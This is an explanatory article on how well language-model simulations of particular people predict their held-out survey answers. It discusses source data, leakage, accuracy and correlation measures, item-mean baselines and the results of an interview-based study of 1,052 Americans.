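# How faithfully AI simulations of particular people behave outside their source data

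## What is a simulation of a particular person, and what lies outside its source data?

A simulation of a particular person is a language model set up to answer questions or act as one real, named individual would. Many papers call it a digital twin. Its source data is the material about the person that it is built from, such as an interview transcript, old survey answers or a few years of posts. Social scientists want to try out surveys and experiments on such simulations before paying human participants. Market researchers want stand-ins for customers, and some developers want software that talks or acts on a person's behalf. Simulations are useful mainly for questions that their source data does not cover, and it is not yet settled how far they still behave like the person on those questions.

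### Language models and the characters they produce

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. Developers first train it on a large collection of books, news articles, code and web conversations, which is called pre-training. To predict that text well, the model has to learn a good deal about the people who wrote it and the people it describes. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives the example of a speech by Barack Obama, which the program can continue plausibly only if it has some model of Obama. Researchers call a character modeled this way a persona. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines the word more tightly, as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. The same persona can write formally at work and casually to friends, so predicting behavior requires knowing both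 the persona and the situation. A list of someone's opinions is therefore not enough, because a simulation also has to get right how the person responds to situations that nobody described to it.

After pre-training, a model will continue almost any text in almost any voice. In post-training, developers adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it gives helpful, accurate and harmless replies in a dialogue with a user. This produces the default assistant, the character a chatbot shows when nobody has given it another role. Marks and colleagues argue that post-training mostly refines one character among the many the model has already learned, though they are unsure how complete that account is. Some measurements fit it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer the same questions in 275 roles and recorded the models' internal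 activity. The dimension along which the roles differed most had ghosts and bards at one end and consultants and reviewers at the other, and the default assistant was close to the consultants' end. Asking a chatbot to answer as a particular parts clerk in Ohio therefore means asking it to move away from the character it was trained to show by default.

The two main ways to make that request are prompting and fine-tuning. A prompt is text that a user or developer gives the model, and it changes what the model predicts next without changing its weights. Fine-tuning changes the weights by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of texts.

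### Building a simulation of one person

Denise Kowalczyk, an invented example, is 58 and runs the parts counter at a truck dealership outside Toledo. The thinnest source data about her would be a handful of demographic traits. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) built five different simulations of each of 1,052 American adults, and the demographic one used age, gender, race, ideology and party. In a simulation of Denise based only on these traits, everything else about her would have to come from what the model has learned about people who share them. A paragraph she writes about herself would be a slightly richer source.

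An interview provides much more source data. Park and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with each participant for about two hours, following a script from the American Voices Project, a national interview study. The script had 99 questions, and the interviewer added about 80 follow-ups on average. Each participant spoke about 6,500 words about their life story, family, work, race and politics.

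Earlier survey answers are the other rich source. Twin-2K-500, the data set behind *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026), was collected for simulating people. It has 500 answers from each of more than two thousand people, plus their answers to 88 further questions for testing. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) examined whether ordinary survey records would also work, using the German Socio-Economic Panel, which offers more than 900 question-and-answer pairs per person for 2023 alone. With all the available items in the prompt, the raw list of past answers outperformed a narrative summary for every model they tried. Park and colleagues, by contrast, lost less than one percentage point of accuracy on survey questions when they replaced interview transcripts with bullet-point summaries, so how much accuracy is lost by summarizing probably depends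 on the material.

When the material is too long to use whole, the builder can store it in pieces and have software retrieve the relevant ones for each question. *Individual Text Corpora Predict User-Specific Knowledge* (2026) cut text from people's web search histories into chunks of 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and put the five chunks closest in meaning to the question into the prompt. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) did something similar with a Dutch survey panel, adding the most similar past answers to a written profile of each person. Retrieval has a weakness for questions outside the source data, because a system that always fetches the five closest chunks will do so even when none of them is relevant.

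Fine-tuning can use data from the person being simulated or from other people. Wigbels, Abusaleh and colleagues (2026), in *From Retrieval to Weights*, trained a separate small add-on to a model's weights for each of 150 people, using web pages from that person's search history. Park and colleagues instead trained a model on *other* participants' interviews and surveys, together with their answers to the same questions used in the test. Such a model learns how people's self-descriptions relate to their answers, then applies this to Denise. Because it needs other people's answers to the target question, its scores are weak evidence of how well it would predict her answers to questions that nobody has answered yet.

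Most of the work so far uses prompts, which are simpler than the phrase "digital twin" suggests. In the format of Park and colleagues, the model would receive one long text that begins by instructing it to simulate a specific real respondent, Denise, and to answer "exactly as this person would," using only what can be inferred about her. Her interview transcript follows, between tags. The text then lists up to four survey questions with their answer options, such as whether she has a supervisor at work, how often she attends religious services, and whether the country spends too much or too little on mass transit. It ends with a reply format that calls for one listed option per question. The researchers compare the model's choices with Denise's. These are held-out questions, meaning that she has answered them but her answers are missing from the prompt. The next batch of questions goes out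 in a new prompt with the same transcript, and nothing carries over from the previous batch unless the builder adds it to the text.

If Denise mentioned her boss twice in the interview, the model can find the answer to a question about a supervisor in the transcript. If she never mentioned mass transit but complained about county taxes and her long drive to work, the model can combine those remarks with general knowledge to infer an answer. Park and colleagues estimated that the interviews contained the answer to about one in ten test items from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, and gave a basis for inferring another four in ten. For around half of the items, the interviews provided neither, even though both the interviews and the survey cover many parts of American life.

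### One person or a population

A different line of research uses the same models to imitate a population. Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, described a population to sixteen models and had them estimate what share of it would choose each answer to a survey question. Other researchers invent respondents one at a time. In *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), each respondent has a set of attributes and answers 100 questions, and the prompt includes up to three of its previous answers. These give the respondent something to be consistent with, but the model generated them too.

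Nobody can check such a respondent individually, because it does not represent one particular person. Many real women fit the description "58, white, Ohio, Republican," and they disagree with one another. Researchers can only compare totals. Suppose 60 percent of a real group favor a proposal and 40 percent oppose it, and a simulated group splits the same way. If the simulated answers are unrelated to which person each one is meant to represent, pairing each with a real member of the group gives agreement in only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of cases. Researchers who compare only totals cannot distinguish this situation from one in which every simulated answer is right.

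When a simulation represents a particular person, each simulated answer can be compared with that person's own answer. Kinzinger and Hartmann point out that researchers can combine simulations of individuals into any group they define, but cannot break a simulated group down into individuals. The comparison doesn't require a detailed prompt. Park and colleagues could check even their demographic simulations person by person, because each short list of traits described a participant who had answered the same questions.

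### From near to far

"Outside the source data" covers everything from a slightly different survey item to a car purchase. The nearest case is a new question on a subject the data covers. For example, Denise talked about her parish, and the test includes a question about prayer. A subject that never came up is further out. Park and colleagues say that an interview about fashion would not be worth collecting for a task about exercise and fitness. Jia and colleagues built part of this distance into their design by using answers from recurring questionnaires on matters such as health, family and politics to predict answers to one-off surveys, many on narrower topics.

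Next, the task can call for a choice instead of an opinion. In the dictator game, a standard economics experiment, a participant receives $5 and decides how much of it to give to another participant. Denise may have sincerely called herself generous in the interview. But the simulation now has to predict what she does when generosity costs her money, and her description of herself is only indirect evidence of that.

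A simulation may also have to predict what a person thinks after its source data ends. Jia and colleagues built their simulations using only answers from before 2023 and tested them on answers from 2023 and 2024. If Denise changes her mind about tariffs in between, because she loses her job or reads something persuasive, her old opinion is the wrong prediction. The simulation would have to reproduce how she changes her mind, and a single interview may show very little of that.

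In a long conversation, the simulation has no list of answer options to choose from. Each reply is also added to the text the model uses to produce the next one, so the simulation's own words accumulate alongside the source data, and an early reply that doesn't fit the person can affect later ones. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) had simulations talk in place of pairs of real people, with four conversations per pair, and compared the outcome with how much the two people had liked each other.

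Open-ended action lies furthest from the source data. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes agents that carry out tasks, such as paying bills or booking flights, from agents that simulate a person's attitudes and behavior. A persona agent does both. If Denise has one that answers her mail and haggles over a used car, it has to choose what to do as well as how she would word it. Its choices are hard to check because she handed the task over, so there is usually no record of what she would have done herself.

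This ordering is rough, because a real task can combine several of these distances and because distance is not the same as difficulty. Jia and colleagues found their simulations most accurate on questions that people answer in much the same way. A generic guess does well on such questions however little the source data contains, so a high score on a question far from the source data may only mean that the question was easy.

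### Two bodies of text, and leakage from each

A simulation of Denise draws on source data about her and on the model's training text, which covers a wide range of people and subjects. The model's builders rarely disclose what the training text contains. Either source can spoil a test through leakage, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), quoting earlier work, describes as any feature of an evaluation that lets a model use "information that it should not have access to."

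Leakage from the source data happens when the answer to a held-out question is already in the prompt, typically because an earlier question was nearly the same. Researchers can check for this directly, as Park and colleagues did when they screened all 54,694 pairings of survey items with interview questions and dropped 27 items that overlapped. When they used survey answers to predict a personality trait, they removed every question about that trait, not just the one they were predicting. What counts as leakage is still a little unclear, since a person can reveal an answer while talking about something else. Park and colleagues consider that a legitimate use of the interview, but a test of how a simulation does on topics outside its source data needs to count those items separately.

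Leakage from the training text is harder to find. The econometrics paper *Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test in which OpenAI's GPT-4o read descriptions of 10,000 bills from the US Congress and predicted whether each would pass the House. It was right 91.2 percent of the time, but only 7.4 percent of the bills passed, so answering "no" every time would have been slightly more accurate. There was stronger evidence of leakage when the model was given only the first half of each description and completed 344 of them word for word. When told to disregard anything after the bill's introduction, it still reproduced 330.

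Surveys have the same problem. Bang and colleagues found that Claude Fable 5.2 estimated the answers to 21 General Social Survey questions as accurately as a random sample of 345 people would. On six other survey programs, its accuracy matched that of samples of only 13 to 79 people. They suggest that the model may have memorized General Social Survey results, which are widely available. Wigbels and colleagues saw a similar pattern on a smaller scale in a knowledge test with 12 published and 24 unpublished items. Their base model did markedly better on the published items, but the human participants did not.

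In these cases, though, only the general pattern of answers leaks. The training text may well reveal how most Americans answer a question about prayer, but it will not contain Denise's answer. A model that has learned the pattern can still score well on her by giving the common answer. This also raises the score of a simulation built only from demographics, so it distorts a comparison between two kinds of source data less than an absolute accuracy figure. Published experiments carry a related risk, because a model whose training text included the finding can reproduce it without simulating anybody.

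The cleanest remedy is to test on material produced after the model was trained. Bang and colleagues collected 250 poll questions from October and early November 2026 for that reason. *Large Language Models* recommends models with openly published weights because they can't have been trained on anything that appeared after their release, whereas a company can keep updating a closed model. For a private person like Denise, a new questionnaire would mostly be enough. But for a politician or a novelist, the model has probably already trained on the speeches or books that a builder would use as source data, and on much of what a tester would hold out.

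## How is faithfulness to one person measured?

Researchers test a simulation by comparing its answers to held-out questions with the person's own answers. They can reduce this comparison to one number in several ways. The choice matters because the same simulation can look close to the person on one measure and barely related to them on another.

### Matches and distances

The simplest measure is exact-match accuracy:

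exact-match accuracy = questions on which the simulation chose the person's own answer ÷ all questions

Counting exact matches suits questions whose options have no order, such as religious affiliation, but it is crude for ordered options. If Denise strongly agrees with a statement, a prediction of "agree" counts as a miss, just as "strongly disagree" would. The measure also tends to get stricter as the options get finer. Park and colleagues, whose study first appeared as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), had participants answer everything again two weeks later. In a subset of 200, people repeated 80 percent of their General Social Survey answers but only 58 percent of their answers to a personality questionnaire, where it is easy to drift between neighboring points on a five-point scale.

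For ordered answers, researchers can measure distance instead. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, used this formula:

accuracy = 1 − (mean absolute deviation ÷ range of the scale)

The mean absolute deviation is the average gap between answer and prediction, whether the prediction is too high or too low. A scale from 1 to 7 has a range of 6, so predicting 6 for someone who answered 5 gives an accuracy of 1 − 1/6, or 0.833.

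Predictions can get substantial scores on both measures without using any information about the individual. In Peng and colleagues' studies, random answers had an accuracy of 0.629. Predicting the midpoint of a scale for everyone can do better. If people's answers were spread evenly over the scale, this would miss by a quarter of the range on average, for an accuracy of 0.75. When Park and colleagues measured exact matches on the General Social Survey, random guessing matched 35.2 percent of answers, and giving every participant the most common answer to each question matched 59.3 percent. A simulation of Denise that matches 60 percent of her answers may therefore contain no information specific to her.

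### Dividing by the person's own consistency

A score of 100 percent is not a sensible target either, because people contradict themselves. Normalized accuracy takes this into account:

normalized accuracy = the simulation's accuracy ÷ the person's test-retest agreement

In the first version of their study, Park and colleagues reported that simulations built from interviews matched 68.85 percent of participants' General Social Survey answers, while participants repeated 81.25 percent of their own answers when asked again. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 0.85, which later papers usually quote.

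A normalized accuracy of 0.85 should be compared with a baseline of about 0.75 rather than with zero. In the revised version of the study, participants repeated 79.5 percent of their answers, while always choosing the most common answer was correct 59.3 percent of the time. Dividing 59.3 by 79.5 gives the baseline. Only accuracy above it is evidence that a simulation captures something about the individual.

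Normalized accuracy can also exceed 1. Suppose Denise has an 80 percent chance of saying yes each time she is asked a certain question, and otherwise says no. Two of her answers will match 68 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A simulation that always says yes will match her answer 80 percent of the time, so its normalized accuracy is 0.80 / 0.68, or about 1.18. It predicts her answer better than her earlier answer does because her earlier answer was partly due to chance.

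The time between a participant's two sets of answers also affects the result. Park and colleagues compared their participants' two-week consistency with published reliability figures from survey panels that reinterviewed people every two years. The two-week figure was higher on 108 of the 131 shared questions. With a longer wait, participants would probably have been less consistent, which would have lowered the denominator and raised the normalized accuracy of the same simulations.

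### Correlation across questions and across people

A correlation measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together:

r = covariance of the two lists ÷ (standard deviation of the first × standard deviation of the second)

The correlation is 1 when the lists rise and fall exactly in step, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls exactly in step with the other's rise. A constant error does not affect it, so predictions that are all two points too high can still have a correlation of 1.

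Researchers can compute two quite different correlations between simulations and people. The correlation across questions measures, for one person, whether the simulation gave high numbers where that person did. The per-question correlation measures, for one question, whether the simulations of people who gave high answers also gave high answers. Papers often report either one simply as "the correlation".

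A prediction that is the same for everybody can still have a high correlation across questions. Suppose four questions, answered on a scale from 0 to 10, have average answers of 9, 7, 3 and 1. Denise answers 8, 9, 2 and 2, and her neighbor answers 10, 5, 4 and 1. A program with no information about either of them predicts the averages for both. Its correlation across questions is 0.92 for Denise and 0.93 for the neighbor. A prediction that reflects only widely shared preferences will correlate with almost anyone's answers, since almost everyone cares more about clean drinking water, for example, than about the color of their mailbox. On any single question, though, the program predicts the same number for both people, so the per-question correlation can't be computed. Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero.

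This happens with real data too. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) reanalyzed the 19 new studies by Peng and colleagues, computing correlations across questions for each of 1,567 participants. The model's predictions, based on each person's earlier survey answers, had an average correlation of 0.350 with that person's answers. The item mean, which is the average answer of all the other participants, had an average correlation of 0.415.

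The two correlations can even rank simulations in opposite orders. Park and colleagues had participants play five economic games in which they decided how much money to keep, give or risk. Across the five games, the correlation with a person's choices was 0.56 for demographic simulations and 0.48 for interview simulations, so the interviews appear to make the simulations worse. Park and colleagues point out that this measure mostly reflects how well a simulation predicts which games lead people to part with more money. When people were compared within each game, the average correlation was 0.04 for demographic simulations and 0.11 for interview simulations. The interviews helped a little with telling generous people from stingy ones, but both correlations are too low to be of much use.

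Per-question correlation has its own limitation, because it can rise without the predictions getting any closer to people's answers. Peng and colleagues illustrate this with two people of similar demographics who rate how much they feel a lack of control. One answers 2 out of 7 and the other answers 4. Demographic simulations might predict 3 for both, while simulations with richer source data might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, so both pairs have an accuracy of 0.833, but only the second pair puts the two people in the right order. The example simplifies a question in their data, on which richer source data raised the correlation from 0.105 to 0.555 and accuracy from 0.892 to 0.907. A researcher who wants to know which of the two people feels less in control could use the second pair of predictions, but someone relying on a simulation of just one of them would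 be a point off with either pair.

Distance and correlation can also give different results when measured within one person. On the five main personality traits, Park and colleagues split each simulation's error into the overall level of the five scores, the spread between the highest and the lowest, and the pattern of which traits are high. Correlation measures only the pattern, and it was nearly the same for simulations built from interviews (0.83) and from survey answers (0.82). But the interview simulations misjudged the level more and exaggerated the spread, so their average error was 0.57 points on a five-point scale, against 0.49 for the survey simulations.

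### Correcting for unreliable answers

Inconsistent answers lower a correlation even when the simulation has the person right. If Denise's answer is partly a matter of chance on the day, no prediction can follow the part that is chance. Spearman's correction estimates what the correlation would be without it:

corrected r = observed r ÷ √(reliability of the people's answers × reliability of the simulations' answers)

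Reliability here is the correlation between two rounds of answers to the same questions. Park and colleagues ran each simulation twice to measure the simulations' reliability. Across people, the personality trait scores of their interview simulations correlated at 0.56 with the participants' own scores. The participants' two rounds correlated at 0.86 and the simulations' two runs at 0.98, so the corrected correlation is 0.56 ÷ √(0.86 × 0.98), or 0.61. People are much less consistent in the economic games, where the same correction raises the correlation from 0.11 to 0.19.

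The corrected figure estimates how well the predictions track the stable part of people's answers. It helps determine whether a low correlation comes from a poor simulation or from people giving inconsistent answers. In the games, the cause is mostly the simulation. The correction doesn't improve any prediction, so someone who uses a simulation to guess what Denise will say tomorrow gets the uncorrected performance.

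Spearman's correction is also safer than dividing the simulation's correlation by the retest correlation for each person and averaging the ratios, as Park and colleagues did in their preregistered measure of normalized correlation. With interviews and survey answers combined, the simulations' average correlation with a person's trait profile was 0.86, and the participants' own retest correlation was 0.95. The individual ratios still averaged 1.00, which would suggest that the simulations reproduced people's answers as well as the people themselves did. A few participants whose two rounds barely correlate can have very large ratios, which presumably raise the average. Spearman's correction gives 0.88 on the same data.

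### Splitting an answer into its parts

All these measures mix knowledge of the question with knowledge of the person. Ahn and colleagues convert every answer to a scale from 0 to 100, then separate the two kinds of knowledge in three steps.

The first step splits an answer into the item mean and the person's deviation from it. Suppose the average answer to a question about trusting other people is 60 and Denise answers 85, a deviation of 25. The second step splits the deviation into stable signal, which would recur if she answered again next month, and temporary noise. A good mood might account for 5 of the 25 points. The third step splits the stable signal into the person signal and the person-by-item signal. The person signal is her general tendency across all questions. If she gives higher numbers than other people to nearly everything, by 6 points on average, then 6 of the remaining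 20 points have little to do with trust. The other 14 are the person-by-item signal, her stable reaction to this particular question.

answer = item mean + person signal + person-by-item signal + noise

85 = 60 + 6 + 14 + 5

A single answer can't be split into these parts, but researchers can estimate how much each part contributes to the variance from two rounds of answers by many people, because stable differences between people show up in both rounds and noise does not. The Twin-2K-500 survey repeated some questions about four weeks after the first round. Ahn and colleagues analyzed 2,057 participants' answers to 49 of these questions. Stable signal made up 61.2 percent of the variance in deviations from the item mean, and noise the other 38.8 percent. Of the 61.2 points, 54.8 were person-by-item signal and only 6.4 were person signal.

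That division makes it harder to build a simulation from a general description, because most of what reliably sets one person apart on a question is specific to that question. The paper's example is a person who likes jazz and dislikes cilantro more than most people do. An overall tendency to give high or low ratings would reveal neither preference. "Stable" here means stable over four weeks, so if some participants remembered their first answers, or misread a question the same way twice, that would also count as person-by-item signal.

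To find out how much of this a simulation captures, Ahn and colleagues subtract the item mean from both lists before correlating them, and square the result:

de-meaned R² = [correlation between (answer − item mean) and (prediction − item mean)]²

The correlation covers all person-question pairs at once. A program that predicts each question's average answer for everyone has a deviation of zero everywhere, so it gets no credit. The highest possible value is the share of stable signal, since nothing predicts the noise. On Twin-2K-500, that ceiling is 61.2 percent. The simulations released with the data set, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, reached 5.28 percent, about 9 percent of the maximum.

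A value this small could mean that the simulations capture nothing about individuals. To test this on the 19-study data, the authors gave each participant's predictions to someone else in the same study, and repeated the swap 10,000 times. Swapping keeps the average and spread of the predictions for each question the same and breaks only the link between a prediction and its person. De-meaned R² was 4.44 percent with the correct pairing and never rose above 0.036 percent with the swapped predictions. So the simulations did contain real information about the people they represented, but very little. Part of the shortfall is systematic bias, because the formula subtracts the *human* mean from the predictions and leaves the model's own average errors in place. Removing those errors as well raises R² only to 5.70 percent.

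Ahn and colleagues also measured how much of each part of the stable signal could be recovered. Participants' own first-round answers, which the model never saw, predicted 58 percent of the person-by-item signal in the second round, while the model predicted about 10 percent. For the person signal, the figures were 88 and 32 percent. The 58 percent shows that the signal exists and that participants weren't answering at random, but a simulation couldn't be expected to reach it on a new question, because there would be no earlier answer to look up.

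The 10 percent is also an average over very different questions. Ten of the 49 questions asked whether the participant supported a particular policy, and on those the model's predictions accounted for 13.4 points of the variance in deviations, out of 55.7 points of person-by-item signal. On 29 questions unrelated to the policy task, the model accounted for only 0.4 points out of 49.7, although people's particular reactions to these questions were nearly as consistent as their reactions to the policies. This fits the idea that source data helps only with questions related to what it records. But the comparison doesn't show whether the records lacked the necessary information or the model failed to use it. A conventional regression did get more out of the same records, but only by learning from other people's answers to the target question.

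### A baseline that ignores the person

The same paper compares simulations with a simple baseline that predicts each participant's answer to a question as the average of the other participants' answers. This baseline was more accurate than the model in all four data sets that Ahn and colleagues examined, by 1.1 to 2.9 points on a 100-point scale.

| Data set | Model | Model's accuracy | Item-mean baseline | De-meaned R² of the model |
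|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 19 studies of Peng and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | 75.8 | 76.9 | 4.4% |
| Twin-2K-500 | GPT-4.1-mini | 72.7 | 75.6 | 5.3% |
| American National Election Studies, 2016 | GPT-3 | 75.3 | 76.6 | 10.8% |
| SocSci210, a collection of 210 experiments | Fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B | 71.4 | 73.3 | 1.8% |

The accuracy formulas differ between data sets, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The election survey has the highest de-meaned R², but that comes mostly from two questions, about party and ideology. On a question about patriotism, the model explained 0.05 percent of the variance.

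In Twin-2K-500, participants' own retest accuracy was 81.6 percent. Normalized by that figure, the model's accuracy is 89 percent, while predicting the item mean for everyone gives 92.6 percent. This explains how one research team could report that these simulations came close to human consistency while another, using per-question correlations, found that they could hardly tell people apart.

The item mean can be calculated only when other people have answered the exact question at issue, and a simulation is most useful when nobody has. Jia and colleagues left such baselines out of their study for this reason. Although the item mean cannot replace a simulation on a new question, it is still needed to evaluate one. If the item mean outperforms a simulation, there is not yet evidence that the simulation's information about the person makes up for its mistakes about the question.

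Simulations can also beat the average. On the General Social Survey, the interview simulations of Park and colleagues were right 69.4 percent of the time, ten percentage points more than if they had always predicted the most common answer. They used a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but the questions probably matter more than the model. Newer models did no better than GPT-4.1 when Ahn and colleagues compared several of them on the 19 studies. The General Social Survey shares many subjects with the interviews, while many of the questions in the other data sets come from experiments, where a life story provides much less relevant information.

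### What published studies have checked

Ahn and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on language models as stand-ins for human respondents and distinguished three levels of fidelity. A simulation has item-mean fidelity if its average answer to each question matches the human average. It has distributional fidelity if its answers also spread out as human answers do. It has individual fidelity if, in addition, each prediction differs from the average in the way that person's answer does. Of the 77 papers, 52 were empirical studies that presented the approach favorably. Among these, 35 tested only averages and similar group-level figures, 11 tested distributions, and 6 compared predictions with each participant's own answers over several questions. All 6 used average error or agreement, and predicting the item mean can also score well on these measures. None reported the item mean as a baseline. The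 first version of Park and colleagues' paper was among the six, and they have since added the most common answer and the sample mean to their comparisons.

The count depends on strict rules. For example, the reviewers put studies that compared one answer per person in the lowest group, even if the predictions were personal. They also added some papers by hand and did not grade the 16 critical papers this way, so the proportions describe their selection, not the whole field. Still, most of the selected papers that recommend simulated respondents contain no evidence about whether any individual simulated respondent resembles a particular person.

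### What the scores leave out

The measures so far score each answer separately, but a person's answers are also related to one another. *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* (2026) treats these relationships as a separate level of testing and finds limited evidence at that level. It cites a study by Choi and colleagues in which simulated respondents who believed a piece of misinformation were also more inclined to share it, as real people are, but the link was stronger than in real people. The paper recommends counting a structure that is tidier than human data as a failure. By that standard, even fairly accurate simulations fail. The average strength of the correlation between two General Social Survey answers was 0.12 among Park and colleagues' participants and 0.21 among their most accurate prompted simulations. A real Denise can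 distrust the government and still want it to spend more on almost everything, but a simulation of her is likely to be more consistent.

Accuracy also doesn't measure whether a simulation can distinguish the questions it has grounds to answer from the ones on which it is guessing. Park and colleagues had their simulations assign probabilities to the answer options. These were well calibrated, meaning options given a 70 percent chance turned out to be the person's answer about 70 percent of the time. The demographic simulations were well calibrated too, but mostly because they stayed close to the general distribution of answers. They scored 0.062 on resolution, a measure of how far the probabilities distinguish one case from another, while simply forecasting the sample's own distribution scores about 0.057. Interview simulations scored 0.089, and adding survey answers raised that to 0.102.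 For questions outside the source data, this may be a more practical test than accuracy, since a simulation that reports its uncertainty correctly can at least leave a question to the person.

The largest gap in these measures is open-ended behavior. The formulas require the person and the simulation to answer the same question, in the same words, on a common scale, and some also require the person to answer twice. Even ordinary studies have to leave out some data because of these requirements. Peng and colleagues could not compute accuracy for 3 of their 164 outcomes because the answers had no fixed range, and Ahn and colleagues used only 49 of the 126 available items in Twin-2K-500 for their main analysis.

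An email to a supplier meets none of the requirements. Denise could write it in many ways and would write it differently next week, so a difference between her version and the simulation's is not necessarily an error. There is no average email to subtract. If the supplier writes back, the simulation's next message responds to a conversation Denise never had.

Averages also count every answer equally, which is reasonable for a survey but misleading for a task. If Denise's agent gets the part number, quantity and delivery date right but agrees to a price she would have refused, it still scores 75% because three of its four choices match hers.

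## How well do simulations predict a person's held-out survey answers?

The often-quoted 85 percent accuracy in the first version of Park and colleagues' study is normalized. Before normalization, the simulations matched about 69 percent of people's answers. In November 2026, the team published a revision with a stricter set of questions and a newer model.

### The interview study

A survey firm recruited American adults from an online panel, with quotas for age, gender, region, race, education and party. In the summer of 2024, participants gave their interviews, then answered the General Social Survey, played the economic games, filled in a personality questionnaire and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. By the firm's count, 1,458 people finished the first round and 1,052 of them finished the second. The sample underrepresented people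 without a high school diploma (2.3 percent, against a target of 10.6 percent) and overrepresented Democrats (35 percent, against a target of 27 percent).

The interviewer followed a script with a time limit for each question, from over ten minutes for "tell me the story of your life" to a few seconds for factual items. Software transcribed each reply, and GPT-4o decided whether to ask a follow-up or move on. If someone mentioned enjoying nature in New Hampshire as a child, it might ask about particular trails. Because models tend to lose track of details in very long prompts, GPT-4o worked from short running notes about the participant and the latest 5,000 characters of conversation. In a pilot with 35 interviews, ten of them conducted by humans, the AI's transcripts were as useful for predicting survey answers as the human interviewers' were.

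Researchers outside the team had written the script, so nobody could have tailored it to the test. The script was still favorable for predicting General Social Survey answers, because it covers many of the same topics, including which party people identify with and how strongly.

Three of the paper's authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of human behavior. The research team designed the study, collected the data and ran the first analyses before the company was founded, and revised the paper afterward.

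### From 85 percent to the revised figures

In 2024, GPT-4o answered 177 survey questions for each participant, based on their interview. The revision drops the 27 questions that overlapped with the interview, such as those about birthplace, marital status and mother's education. On the remaining 150, the same simulations matched 65.6 percent of participants' answers, down from 68.85 percent on all 177. People's own consistency also fell, from 81.25 to 79.5 percent, presumably because most of the dropped questions were about facts that people report the same way every time. The ratio of the simulations' accuracy to people's own consistency is now 0.83.

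Park and colleagues then replaced GPT-4o with Claude Opus 5.5, which raised the accuracy of the interview simulations to 69.4 percent. The questions were harder than those behind the similar earlier figure (on all 177, the newer model reaches 72.4 percent). The demographic simulations improved about as much, from 56.2 to 60.4 percent, so the interview added 9.4 points with the old model and 9.0 with the new one. The newer model seems better at predicting how Americans in general answer this survey, possibly in part from memorized results, but it gains no more from a long interview with a particular person. Extra computation, in the form of twelve times as much text per call, barely changed accuracy in a trial with 64 participants.

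The revised results on the 150 questions are below. The last two columns divide the average accuracies and don't come from the paper.

| Prediction | Accuracy | As a share of retest agreement | Share of the gap between most common answer and retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer for everyone | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 75% | 2% |
| Demographic simulation | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
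| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned open model, interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

The best prompted simulation therefore matched people's answers about 92 percent as often as people matched their own answers when asked again. But it closed only about two thirds of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and people's agreement with themselves. Simulations given only five demographic traits did almost no better than that guess. The comparison is a little unfair to the prompted simulations, because finding the most common answer requires other people's answers, which they didn't have. The fine-tuned model did have them, so its 75.2 percent may not carry over to a new questionnaire.

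The target answers in the table and the survey answers in the prompts both come from the first round. A person in a bad mood that day might have answered both sets of questions more negatively, and the simulation would score higher for matching that mood. Park and colleagues also scored the simulations against answers from the second round. Accuracy fell to 70.7 percent for the combined simulations, 67.7 percent for those with survey answers and 68.5 percent for those with interviews, while the demographic simulations stayed at 60.3 percent. If the most common answer does about equally well in both rounds, the combined simulations' two thirds falls to 56 percent. Someone who builds a simulation today and uses it next month should probably expect the lower figure.

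Accuracy also differs between groups. In simulations based on demographics, accuracy differed by 7.9 points between the best-predicted and worst-predicted ideological groups. In simulations based on both interviews and survey answers, the gap was 5.2 points, which is also how much these groups differ in their own consistency. Differences by race were smaller overall, but the interviews increased them from 1.8 to 3.6 points.

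### Predicting personality

The personality questionnaire has 44 statements and scores people from 1 to 5 on five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Simulations built from survey answers had to predict neuroticism, for example, from the other four traits and the General Social Survey.

The correlations within each person's set of five scores were high (0.83 for interview simulations, 0.86 for the combined ones), in large part because most people have similar profiles. Demographic simulations already reached 0.73, because most people rate themselves as more agreeable than neurotic. The average error is more informative. Predicting the sample average for everybody gave an error of 0.65 points per trait, the same as the demographic simulations. The combined simulations were off by 0.47 points, and participants' own second answers differed from their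 first by 0.30. The combined simulations therefore closed about half the gap between the error from predicting the average and the differences in participants' own answers, somewhat less than on the General Social Survey.

Interviews helped most with neuroticism, where simulations given interviews had an error of 0.62, compared with 0.76 for simulations given demographics. The interview script includes questions about stress, depression and hard times, and the transcripts contained a basis for answering 84 percent of the neuroticism statements, but only 29 percent of the openness statements. On openness, the interview simulations had an error of 0.51, compared with 0.53 for simulations given only a paragraph the person had written, a difference that could be due to chance.

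### Where the correct answers come from

To check how much the transcripts revealed about people's survey answers, Park and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 read those of 200 participants. For each of the 150 survey questions, the model judged whether the person had stated the answer, implied it, or done neither, and it had to cite a supporting passage. On average, people had stated the answer to 10.5 percent of the questions and had either stated or implied it for 41.4 percent, which is the four in ten mentioned in the paper's main text. The model found neither for the remaining 58.6 percent.

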